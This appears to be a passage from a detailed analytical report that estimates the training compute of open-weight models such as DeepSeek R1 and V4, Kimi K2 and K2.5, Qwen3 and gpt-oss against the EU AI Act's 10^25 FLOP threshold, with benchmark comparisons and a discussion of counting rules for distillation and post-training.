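| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and competitive programming, but o1 was ahead in science and well ahead in factual recall. Epoch AI counted six results that favored o1 among the 11 that DeepSeek listed for both models. Because DeepSeek chose the comparisons, Epoch AI suspected that o1 was slightly better overall.

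A model can also do well on a public test because the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. DeepSeek filtered out exact overlaps but concedes that paraphrases may remain. AIME 2025 is a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems, o1 80%, and V3 22%. So R1's parity with o1 on AIME 2024 may slightly overstate its ability, but leaked questions do not explain its large improvement over V3.

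### A large gain from little compute

R1's post-training used 5% as many chip-hours as V3's full training run and probably between 1% and 3% as many operations. It doubled the model's AIME score and raised the share of human Codeforces competitors the model beat from 59% to 96%. A regulator looking only at training compute would see little difference between V3 and R1.

This ability depended on the much larger amount of compute used to pretrain the base model, as well as the 10^23 FLOP used for reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning failed on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer, and only larger models improved substantially.

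R1 also needs more compute each time someone uses it, which neither the EU nor the state count includes. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 62%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 25%. Extra compute at the time of use was not enough on its own. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME 2024 question 64 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

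A more sceptical explanation is that V3-Base had already picked up reasoning from OpenAI's models. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pre-training, but the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. To test whether the method works without such help, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This is good evidence that the method can produce reasoning by itself, but it does not show how much of R1's ability came from the method.

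R1's gains over V3 were largest on tasks where a program can check the answers. R1 improved much less at repairing real software. DeepSeek attributes this to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because the tests take too long to run. R1 scored slightly worse than V3 on IF-Eval.

R1's safety did not keep pace with its capabilities. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 36.4% for V3 and 12.1% for o1. A separate filter on DeepSeek's own service cut R1's figure to 4.3%, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning can also make a dangerous plan more workable. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act would have required the provider to assess and mitigate any systemic risks of this kind.

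### Counting a distilled model

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 samples described above. It used no reinforcement learning on them. The version with 32 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, did better on these four tests than o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model:

| Test | Distilled 32B | Same base, reinforcement learning only | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
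|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 63.6 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 74.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 | 53.8 | 32.9 |

For the second column, DeepSeek trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and it performed clearly worse than the distilled model. Much of the distilled model's ability therefore came from compute spent on the larger model. The EU rules do not count that compute.

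The fine-tuning is easy to calculate. The 804,745 samples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. At three passes, the 6PD rule gives:

6 × 32×10^9 × 3 × 4.3×10^9 ≈ 2.5×10^21 FLOP

The base model's training counts in full, because DeepSeek started from its weights. DeepSeek does not give the number of tokens Alibaba used, so the sum below uses an assumed 18 trillion, a figure from the European Commission's worked examples for small language models. The compute used to generate the samples also counts, because DeepSeek published only a few examples of the data. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create the data, including discarded answers, and treating the chips as running at full 16-bit speed gives a generous upper limit on that compute.

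| Compute spent on | Counted? | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 3.5×10^24 (assumed 18 trillion tokens) |
| Fine-tuning on the samples | Yes | 2.5×10^21 |
| Generating the samples | Yes, as the data are not public | At most 1.8×10^22 |
| Training the parent, including V3 | No | 3.3×10^24 to 3.4×10^24 |
| **Total counted** | | **About 3.5×10^24** |

The total is about 35% of the EU threshold, and almost all of it comes from training the base model. Publishing the samples would have removed the third line and lowered the total by at most 0.5%. The uncertainty in the base model's token count matters more, but Alibaba would have had to train on 52 trillion tokens for the base model alone to reach 10^25 FLOP. Including the parent model's training would raise the total to about 6.9×10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

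The largest distilled model, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, comes closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training its base model took roughly 6.6×10^24 FLOP, about twice as much as V3. Despite the extra compute, the distilled model scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter one.

When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission regards it as the provider responsible for the resulting model only if the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B used less than a thousandth, so by this test DeepSeek is not the provider of its own distilled model. A company that took V3's open weights and repeated everything DeepSeek did to make R1 would not count as a provider either.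 It would have to use 1.1×10^24 FLOP to qualify, at least ten times what R1's post-training probably took.

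## Other open-weight models below 10^25, from Qwen3 and Kimi K2 to gpt-oss and GLM-5

In the thirteen months after R1, four other developers released strong open-weight models that, on the available figures, also stayed below the EU threshold. They were OpenAI and three Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai.

All the models are mixture-of-experts models, so the 6PD rule needs only their active parameters and training tokens. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three stages of pre-training that total about 36 trillion tokens: more than 30 trillion of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and hundreds of billions from long documents. The largest model in the series, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 22 billion active parameters. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both inputs, as does the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) for the successor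 model. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) gives 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion, and the table below pairs that with a provisional figure of 28.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, so that estimate comes from the hardware formula.

| Model and report date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Result beside a closed model |
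|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, May 2025 | 22 billion | About 36 trillion | 4.8×10^24 | 48% | GPQA Diamond 62.9 (GPT-4.1: 66.3) |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 30% | GPQA Diamond 75.1 (Claude Opus 4: 74.9) |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 5.1 billion | Not used | 3.0×10^24 (at 40% utilisation) | 30% | Approaches o4-mini in coding and tool use |
| Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | 32.6 billion | 31.2 trillion, including K2's | 6.1×10^24 | 61% | GPQA Diamond 87.6 (GPT-5.2: 92.4) |
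| GLM-5, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion (provisional) | 6.8×10^24 | 68% | GPQA Diamond 91.2 for its successor GLM-5.2 (Claude Opus 4.8: 91.0) |

Based on Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the later flagships in the last column are very probably above the EU threshold, though a smaller model such as o4-mini may not be.

GLM-5's place in the table is the least secure. The model has 40 billion active parameters, so Z.ai would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly 50% more than the provisional token count, so a moderate error in that count would not put GLM-5 over the threshold. Z.ai's parameter count is also slightly low for estimating compute because it leaves out the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction and does arithmetic for every token. From the dimensions Z.ai gives, that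 layer has just under a billion parameters, and including it raises the estimate to 7.0×10^24 FLOP.

The scores beside GLM-5 are for GLM-5.2, a later version that may have used more total compute. They come from a comparison that Kimi published with the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science and on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks (67.3 against 66.7). It scored much lower on DeepSWE, another programming test (46.2 against 59.0).

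### Kimi K2 did more with less compute than Qwen3

Moonshot trained K2 with a little over 60% of the compute Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B, yet K2 did much better in Moonshot's tests. It scored 65.8 against 34.4 at repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified), 53.7 against 37.0 on recent programming problems, and 49.5 against 24.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. These tests put Qwen3 at a disadvantage, because Alibaba built it to reason at length when asked and Moonshot turned that off. But K2 had no extended reasoning either, and it still came fifth among all models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on some 3,000 votes.

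Moonshot borrowed most of K2's architecture from DeepSeek-V3 but made it sparser. K2 has 384 experts per layer, compared with V3's 256, and still uses eight for each token. It has 54% more total parameters than V3 and 13% fewer active ones. Moonshot had first tested small models, keeping the number of active experts fixed while varying the total, and found that more experts lowered the error at the same compute. According to the curve it fitted, a model that uses one expert in 48, as K2 does, reaches a given error with 1.69 times less compute than one that uses one in eight, and 1.15 times less than one that uses one in 32, as V3 does.

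Moonshot also saved compute through its choice of optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter after an error. Most developers use AdamW. Moonshot used a newer optimiser, Muon, which its earlier experiments had found substantially better for the same compute and model size. At scale, however, Muon can let the scores that determine how much attention one token gives another grow too large. In a test model with 9 billion active parameters, these scores passed 1,000, a level at which training often becomes unstable. Moonshot added a rule that, whenever the scores exceed 100, shrinks the parameters that produce them. K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error.

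Moonshot also had a language model rewrite some of its best texts in different styles, so that K2 could learn the same facts without seeing identical passages. In one test, an early version of K2 scored 23.8% on SimpleQA after training ten times on the original text, and 28.9% after training once on ten rewrites.

This last technique matters for the EU count, which includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a model as large as K2 had generated all 15.5 trillion tokens, at two operations per active parameter per token, generating them would have taken 1.0×10^24 FLOP, and processing the original texts about as much again. K2's total would then be 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. The real addition must be far smaller, because Moonshot rewrote only part of its data and no collection of texts more than twice.

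### gpt-oss-120b, counted from chip-hours

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At 40% utilisation and the chip's 16-bit peak speed, the hardware formula gives:

2.1×10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0×10^24 FLOP

The 40% utilisation is an assumption, but no plausible value puts the model over the threshold. Even at full 16-bit speed for the whole time, the chips would have performed 7.5×10^24 operations. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, it would have needed 67% utilisation to reach 10^25, about four times what DeepSeek achieved with V3.

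The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so by the 6PD rule 3.0×10^24 FLOP corresponds to 98 trillion training tokens, almost three times Qwen3's total. If OpenAI had instead trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did, the compute would have been 1.1×10^24 FLOP and the average utilisation about 15%. Utilisation could be that low because small experts are hard to run efficiently, and the reported hours may also include a lot of reinforcement learning, which would lower the average. A range of 1×10^24 to 3×10^24 FLOP seems reasonable. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer hours.

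In OpenAI's tests of coding and tool use, gpt-oss-120b did better than o3-mini and approached o4-mini, both closed reasoning models that OpenAI had been selling. The systemic-risk duties apply to each model separately, so OpenAI can have them for a larger model such as GPT-4o but not for gpt-oss-120b, even though it cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

OpenAI carried over at least one precaution from the larger GPT-4o, using the filters it had built for that model to remove hazardous biological and similar material from gpt-oss's pre-training data.

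### Kimi K2.5 and the running total

Moonshot built K2.5 from a saved copy of K2 taken near the end of pre-training, which it trained on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images together. It then trained the model on 500 billion tokens in passages of about 32,000 tokens, and on 200 billion in passages of up to 262,000. Because K2.5 was built from K2, its compute under the EU count includes K2's.

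The 6PD rule is less reliable for the long passages because it leaves out attention. DeepSeek's figures allow a rough correction. V3's attention took about 28 billion operations per token on passages of 4,096 tokens. K2 has the same number of layers and half as many attention heads, the parallel units that do this work, so its attention should take about 14 billion operations per token at that length, compared with 196 billion for everything the rule includes. Attention per token grows in proportion to passage length, so at 262,000 tokens it reaches about 900 billion operations, more than four times as many as the rest of the model.

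| Stage | Tokens | 6PD rule (FLOP) | With attention (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 pre-training | 15.5 trillion | 3.03×10^24 | 3.25×10^24 |
| Text and images | 15 trillion | 2.93×10^24 | 3.14×10^24 |
| Long passages | 0.7 trillion | 0.14×10^24 | 0.37×10^24 |
| Total | 31.2 trillion | 6.10×10^24 | 6.76×10^24 |

The last column is slightly high because it assumes every passage had the full length. Moonshot also trained the image-reading part separately on a trillion tokens, but that part is so small that training it adds well under 1%.

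Post-training added more compute, but Moonshot has not given enough detail to calculate how much. The company fine-tuned K2.5 on answers generated by K2, a reasoning version called K2 Thinking and several internal models, then used reinforcement learning on text, images and tools. Part of the reinforcement learning trained K2.5 to divide a task among copies of itself. The copies' parameters stayed fixed during that stage, but running them was part of the training, so their compute seems to count under the Commission's general rule.

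K2.5 would need roughly 12 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to use the remaining 3.2×10^24 FLOP and cross the threshold, at about eight operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run generated about 21 billion tokens, at an average of 4,000 per answer. Moonshot may well have done many times more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did a year earlier, but probably not several hundred times more.

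K2 was at 30% of the threshold and K2.5 is at 61% to 68%. No single run in such a series would look large, but another extension of the same size would take the total to 9.2×10^24 FLOP by 6PD, which is below the threshold, or 10.3×10^24 FLOP with attention included, which is above it. Near the threshold, a provider's legal position could therefore depend on whether it used the 6PD shortcut.

### What the second half of the compute bought

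Doubling K2's training compute did not double anything visible. Much of the improvement between K2 and K2.5 had already arrived with K2 Thinking, which Moonshot made by further training K2 to reason. These are Moonshot's scores, in per cent:

| Test | K2 | K2 Thinking | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.5 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.1 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
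| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions (expert knowledge) | not given | 23.9 | 31.5 |

The mathematics test left K2.5 almost no room to improve, so it is of little use for judging the value of the extra training. K2.5 gained more on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. Much of the new compute went into training K2.5 to read images and video, which K2 could not do.

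Against the closed models of the time, K2.5's results were mixed. It scored 76.8 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.0 for GPT-5.2 and 80.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It led on Humanity's Last Exam with search and other tools, scoring 50.2 to 45.8 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its recall of facts was poor, at 36.9 on SimpleQA Verified compared with 72.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. R1 and V3 had the same weakness. Having few active parameters may explain it, though K2.5's trillion total parameters leave a lot of room to store facts.

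Some of K2.5's ability also depends on the compute used when it runs. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, it scored 60.6 alone and 78.4 when it could run copies of itself to search in parallel.

### Where the count gets lost

Moonshot then released K2.6 with the same dimensions. The model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 32 billion active parameters and compares it with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all newer than the models K2.5 was compared with. Moonshot has not disclosed K2.6's training data or methods. If the company continued training from K2.5, it could have used another 15 to 20 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP, depending on whether attention is counted, but outsiders cannot tell how many it used.

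Moonshot then built K2.7 Code on K2.6, according to LabIndex's *kimi k2.7 code*. The new model scored 62.0 on Moonshot's own programming test, up from K2.6's 50.9. Its training compute counts toward the same running total as K2.6's, which can now only be guessed.

Other companies can also train the model further. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, continued K2.5's pre-training on a large collection that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning. The model's error on Cursor's own code fell by about the same amount each time the training doubled, which gave Cursor a good reason to continue. By the Commission's one-third rule of thumb, Cursor would become the modified model's provider only if it used more than about 2×10^24 FLOP, or 10 trillion tokens at K2.5's size. Any training below that amount seems to count toward nobody's total,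 since Moonshot did not do it and Cursor is not the provider.

### The larger releases of 2026

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, is probably the company's first model above the 10^25 threshold. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion as active, more than three times as many as K2. Training a model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. A dataset the size of the original K2's would bring K3 to 9.7×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and one as large as K2.5's would bring it to 1.9×10^25. K3 has a new architecture, so K2's training compute presumably doesn't count toward its total.

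Moonshot also estimates that K3's design and data make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. If that holds at smaller sizes, a developer using K3's methods could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with K2's methods and 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The company considers K3 weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models.

Mistral, the leading French developer, released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training had improved its scores in coding and cyber defence. Its total of a trillion parameters isn't enough to determine whether its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If Large 4 is as sparse as K2, it could train on about 50 trillion tokens before reaching that threshold, but if a tenth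 of its parameters are active, it could train on fewer than 17 trillion. Training compute is easier to calculate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another of the year's strongest open-weight releases, whose figures put it within 3% of the EU threshold.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the file doesn't show how many tokens it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A regulator would need much less for a 6PD estimate of pre-training compute. The token count for each stage and the name of the starting model would be enough, and chip-hours would provide a check on the estimate.

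*EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, shows how little work this takes. It lists about 235,000 chip-hours for pre-training, 12,000 for a middle stage, 2,000 for training on long passages and 4,000 for post-training. It puts the total at 5.7×10^22 FLOP, which implies about 20% utilisation of the A100 chips, and concludes that the model is a general-purpose one without systemic risk. The paper is plainly right about systemic risk, but it is less clear that the model counts as general-purpose, because 5.7×10^22 is also below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as its rough test for that category.

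## DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model within 3% of the EU line

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released preview versions of two open-weight models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The 6PD rule gives:

6 × 49×10^9 × 33×10^12 ≈ 9.7×10^24 FLOP

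That is 3% below the EU threshold. Another trillion tokens would have closed the gap. (V4-Pro is far below the state trigger.)

Rounding in the published figures does not hide a total above the EU line. The highest values that round to DeepSeek's numbers, 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, would give 9.95×10^24 FLOP. Unlike GLM-5's parameter count, DeepSeek's includes the output layer. With that layer, the dimensions DeepSeek published add up to just under 49 billion active parameters. But the 6PD rule leaves out several kinds of computation, all of which raise the total.

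### What the 6PD rule leaves out

The largest omission is attention, which takes much less compute in V4 than in V3. In every layer, each token attends individually to the 128 most recent tokens. For earlier text, about half the layers compress every four tokens into one entry and attend to the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other layers compress every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries.

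How much this adds depends on the length of the training documents. DeepSeek packed several documents into each training passage but let each token attend only to tokens in its own document. Based on the model's dimensions, documents of 2,000 tokens would add about 4% to the 6PD figure, and documents of 64,000 tokens about 16%. Documents of about 1,000 tokens would be enough to close the 3% gap. DeepSeek started with passages of 4,000 tokens and extended them to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million. It has not published the number of tokens at each stage or the typical length of a document.

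V4-Pro also has V3's extra module for predicting the token after next. The module adds one layer and a second use of the output layer, which together come to about 1.8 billion active parameters, or 3.7% of the model's 49 billion. DeepSeek trained the module along with the rest of the model and used its errors to help adjust the main parameters, so its compute seems to count under the Commission's general rule. That compute alone is just enough to take V4-Pro over the threshold.

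Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, makes a smaller addition of less than 1%. Before each update, it puts every parameter matrix through ten rounds of matrix multiplication. This involves all 1.6 trillion parameters, not only the active ones, but happens only once per batch of up to 94 million tokens.

| Part of pre-training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6PD rule | 9.70×10^24 |
| Attention | 0.41×10^24 to 1.58×10^24 |
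| Extra prediction module | 0.35×10^24 |
| Muon | 0.08×10^24 |
| Total | 1.05×10^25 to 1.17×10^25 |

The attention range is an estimate, and the true figure could be lower if most documents were very short. Even so, V4-Pro's pre-training probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission's guidelines allow the 6PD rule for a model like this one, so DeepSeek could still use it to arrive at 9.7×10^24 FLOP.

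DeepSeek's usual way of counting operations would give a much lower figure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later model, counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter when comparing the compute needed to generate text. Applied to training, that convention could put V4-Pro far below the threshold, but the EU method counts lower-precision operations in full.

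### The post-training share

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much compute V4's post-training took. For the previous model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". The share was 0.2% of chip-hours for V3, by the figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and about 5% for R1. DeepSeek argued in the V3.2 report that open models were falling behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training, so it is unlikely to have cut the share for V4.

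If V4-Pro's post-training took 10% as many operations as the 6PD figure for pre-training, the total would be 1.07×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the 10% refers to cost, and a chip-hour of reinforcement learning performs fewer operations. V3's overall utilisation was 33%, while Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At those rates, a tenth of the chip-hours would add only 1.5% to 6% to the operations. The pre-training figure is 3% below the threshold, so the total could fall on either side.

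At eight operations per active parameter per token, it would take about 760 billion tokens of reinforcement learning to close the gap to the EU threshold. R1-Zero generated roughly 21 billion. But DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist versions of V4. If there were twelve, each would have needed about three times as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero to close the gap, which is plausible for a 2026 model.

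| Post-training, as a share of the 6PD figure | Total with 6PD pre-training | Total with the fuller pre-training count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7×10^24 | 1.05×10^25 to 1.17×10^25 |
| 1.5% | 9.8×10^24 | 1.07×10^25 to 1.19×10^25 |
| 10% | 1.07×10^25 | 1.15×10^25 to 1.27×10^25 |

V4-Pro stays below the threshold only if DeepSeek uses the 6PD shortcut and its countable post-training is also small.

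The Commission's 30% margin covers almost everything in this table. If DeepSeek reported 9.7×10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 6.8×10^24 to 1.26×10^25 and the report would still be accurate enough. But the guidelines also require the provider's best judgement, and a company that knew everything its method left out would raise the total would have trouble defending 9.7×10^24 as its best estimate.

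### How DeepSeek merged the specialists

Much of V4's post-training went into models that DeepSeek did not release. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, programming, instruction following and software tool use, by fine-tuning the base model on examples from that field and then applying the same reinforcement learning method as for R1. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.

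DeepSeek had made specialists for V3.2 too, but there it used them to write training examples. It fine-tuned the final model on those examples and then gave it a round of reinforcement learning on all the fields together. For V4 it replaced this last round with on-policy distillation, in which the final model, called the student, learns from the specialists' reactions to its own answers:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem, for example in mathematics.
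2. The mathematics specialist reads the answer and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could have come next. Its parameters stay fixed.
3. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The quantity that training reduces is:

L = Σ_i w_i · D(student ‖ specialist i)

Here w_i is the weight given to specialist i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each 50% while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. Then D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. D is zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's.

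Developers often simplify this step by comparing only the probabilities of the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this made the training signal noisy and often unstable, so it compared the probabilities of all of the roughly 129,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives the student far more information at each position than reinforcement learning, where one reward covers a whole answer.

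### Whether the specialists' training counts

The EU guidelines have no rule for this procedure. It resembles two cases that the European Commission treats in opposite ways.

| Compute spent on | Does it count toward V4-Pro's total? |
|---|---|
| The student's answers and the updates to its parameters | Yes |
| The specialists' reading of those answers | Probably, as it produces private training data |
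| The specialists' own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not if they are parents in distillation, but yes if DeepSeek merged them |

Under a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines, the specialists' training compute does not count towards the student's total, because the specialists are parent models and the student learns only from their outputs. If DeepSeek had instead averaged the specialists' parameters, all of their training compute would have counted.

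But DeepSeek describes the procedure as a way to merge the specialists' abilities into one model without merging weights, which often reduces performance. DeepSeek made the specialists for this purpose, from the same base model as the student. Their training contributed to V4-Pro's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test for what to include. Under the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, a specialist is arguably V4-Pro at an intermediate stage. This second reading seems closer to the purpose of a cumulative count, though a provider could reasonably rely on the first.

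Erben and colleagues drew the same distinction. They would count only the compute used to run a teacher with fixed parameters, but for merged models they would count the shared base once and add each specialist's own training. V4 technically fits the first case, but its purpose matches the second. They also proposed that providers should not have to track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks. V4-Pro's entire post-training could fall under that exemption, even though adding 3% to the model's compute total would be enough to move it across the EU line.

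The exclusion for separate reward models does not apply. For tasks such as writing, where a program cannot check the answers, DeepSeek used each model itself to grade answers and trained its grading and answering together.

These questions matter most if DeepSeek uses the 6PD figure for pre-training. Suppose post-training added 10% to that figure. V4-Pro would then exceed the threshold if the specialists' training is counted. Otherwise, it would exceed the threshold only if the distillation stage used more than 31% of all post-training compute. Under the fuller pre-training count, V4-Pro is probably above the threshold before post-training begins.

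DeepSeek, Epoch AI and the Commission appear not to have said publicly which side of the threshold V4-Pro is on. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) calls V4 a general-purpose AI model, which is the Act's term, but does not give its training compute or mention the threshold. After the release, the website Tech Jacks Solutions called the matter an open question and described Epoch AI's estimate as pending.

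DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the free and open-source MIT licence, so the answer also determines whether the model can qualify for the open-source exemption from the documentation duty.

### Scores against the closed models of April 2026

DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with the strongest closed models it could test, each at high or maximum reasoning effort. The table also includes V4-Flash, a model with 13 billion active parameters that DeepSeek trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the 6PD rule, that training took 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold. Scores are percentages except for the two ratings.

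| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 34.8 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 34.1 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.8 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
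| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 3052 | 3206 | not given | 3168 | 3052 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 79.0 | 80.6 | 80.8 | not given | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 56.9 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, rating) | 1395 | 1554 | 1619 | 1674 | 1314 |

V4-Pro was about level with the closed models at repairing software and slightly ahead in competitive programming. It was behind all three in science and expert knowledge. Its recall of facts, a weak point of V3, R1 and Kimi K2.5, was better than that of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but well below Gemini's. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. The comparison was out of date when V4-Pro was released, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same day, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and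 V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*.

DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro on 30 programming tasks from its own engineers' work, which are less likely to have leaked into training data. V4-Pro completed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning. The difference between 67% and 70% is a single task.

V4-Flash had about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute, but scored within half a point of it in competition mathematics and within two points in science and software repair. This is partly because reasoning longer can make up for a smaller model. V4-Flash scored 3052 on Codeforces at its maximum effort, while V4-Pro scored 2919 at the next-highest effort level. Longer reasoning helped less with facts the smaller model had never stored. On SimpleQA Verified, V4-Flash scored 34.1 at maximum effort, while V4-Pro scored 45.0 without extended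 reasoning. V4-Flash was also 11 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

V4-Flash is clearly below the EU threshold, whether or not V4-Pro is. The omissions that matter so much for V4-Pro would have to quadruple V4-Flash's total to put it over the threshold.

### The later releases of 2026

On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preview with a finished version, V4-Pro-0813. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes it as the preview's structure with an added module that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up text generation. DeepSeek's scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 37.7 to 42.7 without tools and from 48.2 to 60.0 with them.

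DeepSeek has not disclosed the compute behind these gains. If it continued from the preview's parameters, as seems likely, the new training counts toward the same total, and even a modest update could bring that total to 10^25. For V3.2, DeepSeek continued pre-training an existing model on about 944 billion tokens. The same amount of training for V4-Pro would add 2.8×10^23 FLOP and bring the 6PD total to 9.98×10^24, before any post-training. The August version is therefore more likely than the preview to be above the threshold. However, DeepSeek may have added only reinforcement learning, using the same distillation method, in which case the uncertainty about specialists applies again.

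V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, raises no such doubt. It has a new architecture and DeepSeek pre-trained it separately, so the compute for the earlier V4 models does not carry over. The model is split into two halves. When it reads a prompt, most tokens pass through only the first half, which uses 8 billion active parameters, but generating text takes both halves and 16 billion. Pre-training requires a prediction at every position, so 16 billion is the right figure for the 6PD rule:

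6 × 16×10^9 × 45×10^12 ≈ 4.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek used the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation as for V4. How the Commission would treat the specialist models hardly matters here, because post-training would have to take about 1.3 times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP.

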